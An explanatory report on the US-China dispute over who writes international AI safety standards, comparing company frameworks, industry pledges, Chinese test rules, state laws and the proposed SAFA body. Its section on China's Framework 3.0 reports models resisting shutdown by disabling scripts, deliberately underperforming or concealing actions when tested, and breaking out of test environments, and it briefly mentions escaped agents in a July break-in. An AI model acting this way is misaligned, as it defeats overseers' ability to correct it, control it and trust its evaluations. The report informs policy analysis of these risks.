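# US and Chinese AI labs and the dispute over who writes international AI safety standards

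## What an AI safety standard is and who can write one

An AI safety standard is a written, testable requirement for how a developer evaluates, secures, monitors or releases an artificial intelligence model. Most of the current argument concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The AI labs that build them, which are companies and institutes, are mostly in the United States and China. The two countries have no common set of safety standards for these models. American labs have begun to draft one. Chinese developers, officials and researchers object to rules that their competitors write, and the Chinese government wants the United Nations to have the main role.

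Two texts from September 2026 illustrate the dispute. On 14 September China Daily, an English-language newspaper run by the Chinese state, published an editorial on a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of the American lab Anthropic, to slow the growth of frontier capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had endorsed the plan. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the editorial compared the plan to a club that settles its rules before anyone has seen the guest list, and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A week later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for frontier models. OpenAI wanted to build on the AI safety institutes of ten other countries, and the list of them in Constantin's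 *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) does not include China. The editorial predates OpenAI's post and so cannot be a reply to it, but its complaint applies to the post at least as well as to Amodei's plan. Two days after the post, China Daily's opinion piece *Checks and balances* (2026) described inclusion and openness as "necessary foundations" for global AI governance.

### One requirement in four kinds of document

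One safety requirement is to find out, before releasing a model, how much it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. To do this, testers give the model some tools, set it a series of hacking tasks on practice systems, and compare the number it completes with a limit. The same test can appear in a company's safety framework, a voluntary commitment, a technical standard or a law, and what happens to a lab that skips it depends almost entirely on which of these it appears in.

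A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the scope of testing, how the company determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and which safeguards must then be in place, some of them before the company uses the model internally. OpenAI writes these rules, and its own staff decide whether a model's results on hacking tests cross the threshold, with outsiders taking part on terms the company sets. If OpenAI released a model without running those tests, it would break its own rule. Staff might protest and customers might leave, but the framework by itself gives no outsider the power to stop the release, and the company can rewrite the document.

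In a voluntary commitment, a lab makes its promise to someone else. In late September, technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, they pledged internal monitoring of their models, a team to verify it, outside auditors and independent board oversight. President Trump called the pledges "morally binding", which suggests they are not legally binding. Voluntary commitments can still lead to real outside scrutiny. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says its testing partnerships with American and British government institutes led to concrete improvements to its systems. But every signatory has to agree to the text of a commitment, and a lab that later drops the cyber test loses little besides goodwill.

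A technical standard fixes the test in enough detail that two groups of strangers could run it and get comparable results. This is harder than it sounds. A model with a command line and fifty attempts will break into more practice targets than the same model with no tools and one attempt, so a lab can report a reassuringly low score without telling a single lie. OpenAI accordingly wants evaluators to disclose:

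- which system they tested, and which tools it had;
- the harness, meaning the software that leads the model through the tasks;
- the methods they used to draw out its full ability;
- the resources available to it;
- the checks they ran on the results.

Usually a committee writes the standard and an independent assessor checks whether a lab meets it. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, to write specifications that such assessors could use. A lab that fails gets no certificate, which harms it only if a customer or a government has asked for one. OpenAI wrote that the standards it proposed in September "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", in a post quoted by Constantin. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law.

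California, New York and Illinois already have laws requiring top developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). The three laws also provide for safety incident reports, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability, according to OpenAI's *Public policy agenda*. Legislators write these rules, so a lab that conceals its cyber testing must answer to the state. But a duty to disclose a test is weaker than a duty to pass one, because a lab with a weak cyber test could comply by describing it accurately. The substance of the test has to come from the lab's own framework or from a standard. OpenAI keeps a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which adapts parts of its internal practice to specific legal obligations. Congress has passed no federal equivalent of the state laws. ThePrint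 reported that OpenAI was urging it to adopt binding testing standards, independent assessments and incident-reporting rules before it adjourns in December.

These categories fit China less well. Chinese authorities have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. It would be a technical standard with the force of law from the start. CNA reported that Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters it would be the first of its kind in the world. China also requires tests before companies launch consumer AI products, a stronger rule than any in the United States, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a summary of an interview with Tse.

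The word "framework" is also ambiguous. Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on the same Monday as China Daily's editorial. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that this version updates a classification of risks and recommends safeguards. The Chinese document is state guidance for a whole industry, while OpenAI's framework is the company's account of what it will do itself. Calling them "the American framework" and "the Chinese framework" obscures their different authors, readers and purposes.

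### The labs and the bodies around them

Five American labs matter most in this dispute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes its own family of models. Elon Musk's xAI, which some of the press now calls SpaceXAI, makes Grok.

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known abroad, because its R1 model took more than a trillion dollars off the value of American technology stocks in January 2025. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models. MiniMax is another young specialist, while Alibaba and Tencent are internet giants that also train models. Soon after R1 appeared, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the companies able to train such systems were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, "perhaps Meta and xAI", and now maybe DeepSeek. That list is now out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state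 media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes many users moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 on its low-cost setting.

Chinese labs have increasingly published open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private and sell access. This commercial difference affects almost every clause of a possible standard.

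The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, evaluates frontier models for the US government. OpenAI wants the federal government in charge of such testing because, according to its *A blueprint for a federal framework*, the government has classified intelligence and security expertise that no private company can replicate. Leading American developers also work out shared safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that OpenAI helped found.

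China divides the work differently. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issues the AI Safety Governance Framework. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities and research institutes that represents China abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, unlike the American and British institutes, CnAISDA did not test models itself, although several of its members did. CAISI therefore has no exact counterpart in China. An American official who wanted to compare cyber test results would have to work out whether to contact the network, one of its members or a ministry.

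Two international venues come up often. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO and IEC) run a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, in which national standards bodies vote on the texts. The United Nations has no means of testing frontier models, but nearly every country is a member. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reproduces an October 2023 passage in which China's foreign ministry said it supported discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. The American government is less supportive, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI before the Security Council in September, according to The Indian Express.

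None of these bodies has an exclusive right to write standards. A few companies can agree on a text and start following it. OpenAI says in *AI policy window* that it will work with other frontier labs on such an effort, "with or without government support".

### Why it matters who holds the pen

Few people on either side defend separate national rulebooks. *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a university institute in Beijing, warns that they would produce conflicting standards and make companies pay for compliance several times over. OpenAI also asks for compatible approaches. There is a decent argument for letting the labs write the first draft, since they have the models and have run the tests. A committee without that experience could easily specify a test that measures nothing useful. But each choice a drafter makes burdens some developers more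 than others.

Whoever writes an AI safety standard has to decide which risks it covers. According to ChinaTechNews, the American AI community looks at dangers to humanity as a whole, while the Chinese one pays more attention to social order, data security and the upbringing of children. Singer and colleagues report that Chinese evaluators, much like Western ones, check whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, but also check for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image. Anthropic seems very unlikely to accept that second check as a safety requirement. Tse sees a narrower gap, telling reporters that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently. The ranking still matters in a standard, because developers pay to test for the risks it lists.

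A standard's thresholds can affect competing labs differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and that one lab's model completes 35 and its rival's 45. Only the rival would need the safeguards, whereas a limit of 50 would exempt both labs and a limit of 30 would cover both. A drafter who knows its own score and can guess its rival's therefore has an interest in where the limit is set, even if it is sincerely trying to choose the right one. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a related point that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster made before the September summit between the two presidents. The account said that all participating parties must jointly draw the line between real security threats and "mere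 technological competition".

The choice of test can matter more than the number. OpenAI has proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and it favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for setting them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and raise *e* to the result:

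perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token *i* | the tokens before it) )

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. But the figure depends on which text the lab uses and how it splits that text into tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values are hard to compare between labs and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. These problems don't imply bad faith by OpenAI, which says it published the figures to help build a common measure of progress. Still, a competitor in Beijing would be right to hesitate before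 accepting limits based on a measure that only OpenAI can currently verify.

A standard can also set the safeguards that must follow a bad result. One clause might require developers to watch for users who attempt cyberattacks and cut off their access. A lab that runs its model on its own servers could comply with fairly modest changes. Moonshot can't cut off access to a model whose parameters it has already published, and could comply in future only by giving up open release. If a clause instead required every lab to let outside security teams inspect its parameters, Moonshot would already comply, while OpenAI would have to expose what it sells.

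Both clauses can be defended on safety grounds. Experts warn that people can modify and redistribute open-weight models with little oversight, so a rule that falls heavily on such models need not be protectionist. On the other side, CNA reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. In its September proposal, OpenAI says standards should favour no particular company, country or business model. That is the right aim, but readers can't judge whether each clause meets it until the clauses are written.

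Drafting early is an advantage because later participants argue over the wording of a document whose structure someone else chose. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after a White House executive order on AI. Washington was still searching for an approach at the time, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup*.

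A voluntary standard can also become compulsory without legislation if large customers or whole markets start to require certification. In 2025 an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily welcomed Beijing's proposal for a global AI governance body because the body would set the technical standards and certification regimes that companies "in the US and other Western countries will need to adhere to".

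## What American and Chinese developers already promise and test

Who writes the standards would matter much less if American and Chinese developers already ran the same tests and stopped in response to the same results. Their written promises about testing are similar, and lawmakers or officials in both countries now treat loss of human control over AI as a real risk. The two countries differ more on what a developer must do after a bad result, and they differ most in law. China requires developers to test for political content before a public launch, while some American states require them to disclose how they test for catastrophes.

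### The industry promises of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul held by the British and South Korean governments. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the summit, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies. That December seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic equivalent, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it.

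Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the two texts and found similar and sometimes identical wording. Both groups promised to look for severe threats through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. They also promised to tell governments and the public about their models' capabilities and limits, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. On these three points, a company could have signed either text without changing its plans, partly because the clauses are loose. Neither text specifies which tools the testers give the model, how many attempts it gets or what score counts as a failure.

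The Chinese signatories promised more on data and infrastructure security, and they added a line on safety measures for open-source projects. That line is unsurprising because the signatories include DeepSeek, which is known internationally for models that anyone can download.

The important difference is over risk thresholds. The Seoul signatories promised to decide in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable and what they would do if a model approached it. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below that level, they would not develop or deploy the model. The Chinese text has no equivalent commitment. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and was still dealing with the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

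Another possible reason is that developers behind the frontier reach any given danger level later, so they have had less occasion to decide how to respond to it. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. If this is the explanation, it will weaken as the gap narrows.

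The missing clause may have mattered less than it appears, because the Seoul Commitments obliged the American labs to have a stopping point but let each signatory choose its own threshold. A lab could keep the promise by setting the limit so high that none of its models would reach it for years.

The two pledges also carry different political weight. The industry ministry guides China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the consortium that led the work on the Chinese text. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups drafted recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, and Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to them. A voluntary promise in China can therefore become the basis for a regulation. Something similar may be happening with AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, thirteen Chinese companies have signed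 the alliance's agent safety commitments, and in May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on agents. The order of events fits the pattern but doesn't show that the commitments shaped the policy.

### What Chinese rules make developers test

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and cover companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots, must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing states who runs the service, what kind of algorithm it uses and how the company has assessed the risks.

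TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, spelled out that assessment in a technical document in February 2024 and later turned it into a recommended national standard. The developer compiles at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover 31 listed risks. The list begins with political content, such as inciting people to subvert state power, damaging the national image and promoting separatism. It then covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

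In rough outline, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. A developer could pass that test by training the model to refuse nearly everything, so TC260 added two more sets of questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one set. The other set contains harmless questions, including some about Chinese politics and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them.

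The test has a pass mark, but it measures what a model is willing to say, whereas the hacking tests that American labs run measure what a model can do with tools and time. The results can differ widely. A model that refuses every malware request in the test would score well even if it could break into a bank's network once somebody had trained the refusals out of it, which is quite feasible with an open-weight model. None of the 31 risks is specific to biological or chemical weapons.

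The timing of the test leaves another gap. The duties begin when a company offers a service to the public, so they don't cover a model that the company uses only internally. An AI system could get out of control during training or internal use before the test was required. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, requires some safeguards before internal use, although OpenAI enforces the framework itself.

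China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that important parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This is a good reason to keep the Chinese list of political risks out of an international standard, but a weaker reason to ignore the testing procedure. A committee could adopt a fixed question bank and a penalty for excessive refusal but write entirely different questions.

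The agent policy of May 2026 covers more than speech. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, it identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and requires developers to improve at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users must know about decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. These rules require developers to have certain capabilities, but a duty to "improve" them is hard to enforce. A regulator could show that a developer had no way of stopping its agent, but would struggle to show that a developer with a poor method had not improved it enough. The mandatory agent standard that Chinese authorities are drafting could supply the measurements needed to judge this.

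### Framework 3.0 and loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, is the fullest official Chinese account of what can go wrong with advanced AI. Researchers, institutes and companies helped to write it under the regulator's guidance. In the preface, TC260 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems increasingly do the work of improving AI systems. It adds that people could lose the ability to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress. Apart from its official phrasing, the passage is similar to what American labs publish.

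The section on model risks is more concrete. TC260 lists models that acquire system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around security protections, deceive the people evaluating them, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user ordered them to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
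- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to break out and intrude into real external systems, in order to raise their scores.

TC260 names no models and cites no Chinese experiments for these cases, so they are not independent evidence that the behaviour occurs. They do show that Chinese standard-setters take the foreign reports seriously enough to base a risk category on them. TC260 also concludes that a model able to fool its evaluators makes the evaluation less trustworthy, which is the most important consequence for any standard.

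Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already seen growing official worry about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the committee's work a year earlier. In a July 2026 speech quoted by MIRI, Xi Jinping called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would always remain under human control. TC260 repeats this almost word for word in its fifth principle. A Chinese official who wants to work on the problem can now cite the president, which counts for a lot in Beijing, but the wording includes no test that anyone could run.

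The framework describes many of the same cyberattack risks as American documents. TC260 expects that unskilled people will be able to carry out complex attacks by giving AI plain-language instructions, and that defences built on fixed rules will fail. It also describes an agent that starts an attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate task, because breaking a rule helps it complete the task.

The committee sees safety problems with both closed and open models. It points out that the vendor of a closed model designs the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. Users can weaken or remove the safeguards of an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy. OpenAI and Moonshot could each use these findings to criticize the other's approach.

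Other parts of TC260's framework would be much harder to carry into a shared standard. It counts the export controls of "certain countries" among the inherent risks of AI, because they can cut off chips, software and services. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, says the framework covers the catastrophic risks that Americans worry about and several they leave out, such as "cognitive warfare" and unlawful content that threatens state ideology. An appendix to the framework lists respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI, and CAISI seems unlikely to test models for either.

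*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), from China's state broadcaster 央广网, describes safety requirements for developers at every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. For evaluation, the company assesses itself, a third party checks the result, and the regulator re-examines a sample. The scheme includes no evaluator embedded in the lab with continuing access.

The advice on agents is the most practical part. According to OhmyNews's summary, a developer should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk operations, and revoke the agent's credentials when its service ends. The commentary aptly compares this to personnel management. Most of it is standard security practice, which an American company could adopt without conceding anything about who governs AI.

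American safety frameworks and China's TC260 both consider capability, but in an American framework a dangerous capability can trigger safeguards by itself, before anyone uses the model. TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. OhmyNews therefore overstates the contrast when it says that Americans regulate according to how powerful a model is and China according to what an AI system does.

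Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

The question bank also came from a TC260 document without the force of law, but it matters because regulators look for it when they review a chatbot. The loss-of-control provisions could matter in the same way only if someone turns them into tests. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told the state broadcaster that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网.

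### What American labs publish and what state laws add

Most of the American signatories have followed up the Seoul Commitments with safety frameworks, several of which they have since revised. Google DeepMind, for example, published its first version in May 2024, a second in February 2025 and a third that September, which it updated in April 2026. The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that the third version would cover harmful manipulation, as well as models that might interfere with their operators' ability to redirect them or shut them down. The second concern is very close to the behaviour TC260 described a year later.

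Anyone can read these documents and check whether a new version is weaker than the last, but developers don't need outside approval to change them. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April update an improvement overall, with a stronger security standard. It also found the new governance section thin and concluded that the framework still relied on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". The same complaint applies to OpenAI's framework.

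The leading American labs also publish system cards with major releases, which are reports on the tests they ran and the results. These typically cover hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and signs that a model deceives its testers or could speed up AI research. Readers learn a good deal from them, but the lab chooses which tests to run and what to leave out.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes part of this compulsory. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Covered causes include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological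 or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's law imposes similar duties from 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident. The Illinois law follows the same general pattern.

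California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. A lab that voluntarily commits to a test in its framework and then skips it has therefore broken the law. This gives the lab's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague. For a company with billions in revenue, the publicity is probably a bigger worry than the fine.

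The Chinese and American legal systems have almost opposite strengths. A Chinese developer must reach a minimum test score before launching a chatbot, but the tests mostly cover matters that Americans would not call safety. A large American developer must report publicly on the dangers that worry safety researchers most, but it can legally release a model even if every test result is alarming.

### How much Chinese developers disclose

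By Concordia AI's count, five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. A company counts if it reported any results in those twelve months, whether it published a short table of refusal scores or a thorough study of weapons risks, and whether it reported on every model or only once. A company that tested carefully but kept the results to itself, or gave them only to the regulator, would count the same as one that never tested. With only ten companies, one company's decision to start or stop reporting would change the result by ten percentage points.

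Nobody seems to have made the same count of American developers, so the figure cannot show that Chinese labs disclose less. They probably do, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely publish system cards. A fair comparison would apply one definition of "safety evaluation results" to both countries over the same year.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a common scale. A panel of reviewers graded companies from several regions and gave failing grades to three: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe. The institute concluded that inadequate safety was a global problem rather than a regional one. The grades combine many factors, and the panel also criticised companies over military work, so nobody can convert the grades into a disclosure rate. But they make it hard to argue that a lab's nationality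 determines how careful it is. An American drafter who proposed domestic practice as the international model would have to account for xAI's failing grade.

State-linked institutes do much of the public testing in China, and their record is uneven. CAICT's first AI safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered whether models showed an appetite for power or hostility to humanity. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Hallucination has little to do with whether a model would resist being switched off. The institute had moved away from loss of control while Chinese standard-setters were paying more attention to it.

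CAICT has since extended its testing to more areas. In November 2025 it published its first full set of security results for models that write code, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it then invited companies to register their models for evaluations in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. Registration is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

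Concordia AI also runs its own evaluations, on a platform that tracks the risks of frontier models. It reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that in the first quarter of 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If that is right, developers have made the least recent progress on loss of control, a risk that officials in Beijing and researchers in San Francisco now describe in nearly the same words.

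The table compares the two sides by risk. "Duty" covers only laws and binding rules, so Framework 3.0 appears under Chinese practice.

| Risk | American practice | American duty | Chinese practice | Chinese duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Labs set models hacking tasks and publish results in system cards | Large developers disclose how they assess catastrophic cyber risk (state laws); no pass mark | CAICT tests coding models; Framework 3.0 covers attacks that agents start themselves | Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour; a mandatory agent standard is in draft |
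| Biological and chemical | Labs test whether a model helps people make weapons and publish summaries | Large developers disclose how they assess the risk; no pass mark | Some evaluators test for advice on dangerous chemicals | No specific item among the 31 risks in the question bank |
| Loss of control | Labs test for deception and for the ability to speed up AI research; Google DeepMind's framework covers resistance to shutdown | Large developers disclose how they assess the risk and report critical incidents | Framework 3.0 names deception, hidden abilities and resistance to shutdown; CAICT's 2025 benchmark update left out power-seeking | The agent policy of May 2026 names the risk and requires better means of intervention |
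| Political content | Some labs publish tests of political bias | No test before release | Developers test answers against a question bank and give the results to the regulator | Assessment before public launch: at least 2,000 questions, with 90 per cent of sampled answers acceptable |

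## How American labs propose to write the standards

American state laws require large developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, but no American law sets a score that a model must reach. The leading labs are trying to fill that gap in two ways. One is a private standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would set up. The other is for US officials to develop standards with friendly governments, each of which would decide what to enforce. OpenAI is pursuing both. Neither plan, as its backers have described it so far, gives Chinese developers a vote, although they might have to meet the standards anyway to win customers abroad.

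### SAFA, a private authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

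The details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies meant to create the body "on their own, without government oversight", and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan (2026) relayed the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but warned that her outlet had not verified it. By early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch.

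A fuller account of the same report appeared on a Chinese financial news site. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would:

- support tests by third parties before a lab deploys a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what each lab must do to keep the voluntary promises it has already made;
- certify independent auditors.

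The work on the labs' existing pledges could be the most useful, since those pledges so far let each company choose its own thresholds. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the government's evaluator, already does some testing, but some members of the group want to add more because they doubt that CAISI has the resources to test increasingly complex models. How the two bodies would divide the work is also undecided.

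The three companies are drafting the plan, but no charter is public. Outsiders don't know who would vote on a standard, whether members' votes would count equally, or whether anyone from outside the industry would have a vote. The people under discussion for the top jobs give some idea of the body its planners want. 李 lists Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and also advises CAISI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports that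 they had not yet formally contacted some of the people on the list. All the candidates are known for their work in American politics, business or research, which would suit a domestic regulator better than a body that writes world standards.

The comparison with FINRA makes SAFA look stronger than it would be. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have no compulsory membership and no government agency overseeing it, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. If Anthropic failed a SAFA audit, the other members could presumably publish the result or expel the company, but Anthropic could keep selling Claude.

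The labs did not originally want to exclude the government. According to 李, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved. The government would not oversee SAFA, but it did encourage the labs to do something similar.

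It is not publicly known whether Chinese or other foreign companies could join. The planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models. But SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so any model that reached them could later come under its standards. A future Kimi model from Moonshot, for example, could count as a frontier model under a test that three competitors wrote. SAFA could not force Moonshot to act, but a European bank could apply some pressure by refusing to run any model that a SAFA-certified auditor had not checked.

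### Rivals in one room

US antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and SAFA's founders compete with each other in most of what they sell. The Straits Times reported that the head of the Canadian lab Cohere has already accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to. Sharing a method for measuring how well a model can hack would restrain competition very little. Pacing would restrain it quite a lot, because it roughly means a shared promise to hold back any model above a certain level until safeguards catch up. Customers would wait longer and get a weaker product because the sellers had agreed to it. The companies would have to argue that the safety benefit justified this, possibly before a judge who had no way to measure it.

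*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private fire-safety association's meeting with their own recruits, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that governments' frequent adoption of the association's code did not make the steel makers immune from an antitrust claim. The case is a good reason for SAFA to settle its voting rules early and to give some votes to people who don't work for its founders.

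Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, put collective safety above the need for an antitrust exemption, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. He pointed to the aviation industry, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The comparison works well for incident reports, which airlines and aircraft makers share, but less well for pacing, since a government regulator, rather than Boeing and Airbus, decides when an aircraft may fly.

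A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly now part of a defence act, would give companies a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would let Google warn Anthropic about an attack, but would probably not let the two agree to delay a model. A Chinese company also seems unlikely to become a full member of a body whose other members regularly discuss Chinese espionage.

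### Appia and the White House Accord

OpenAI's other private project, the Appia Foundation, might be easier for foreign companies to use. It plans to turn existing international standards and frameworks into criteria that an assessor can check. The criteria would be modular, so that evidence about one company's model would still be useful when another company built a product on that model. OpenAI also takes part in the ISO and IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, where the Chinese and American national standards bodies each have a vote. Text that Chinese experts helped to write could therefore reach Appia's assessors through ISO. OpenAI's announcement gives no voting rules for Appia and doesn't list its other members.

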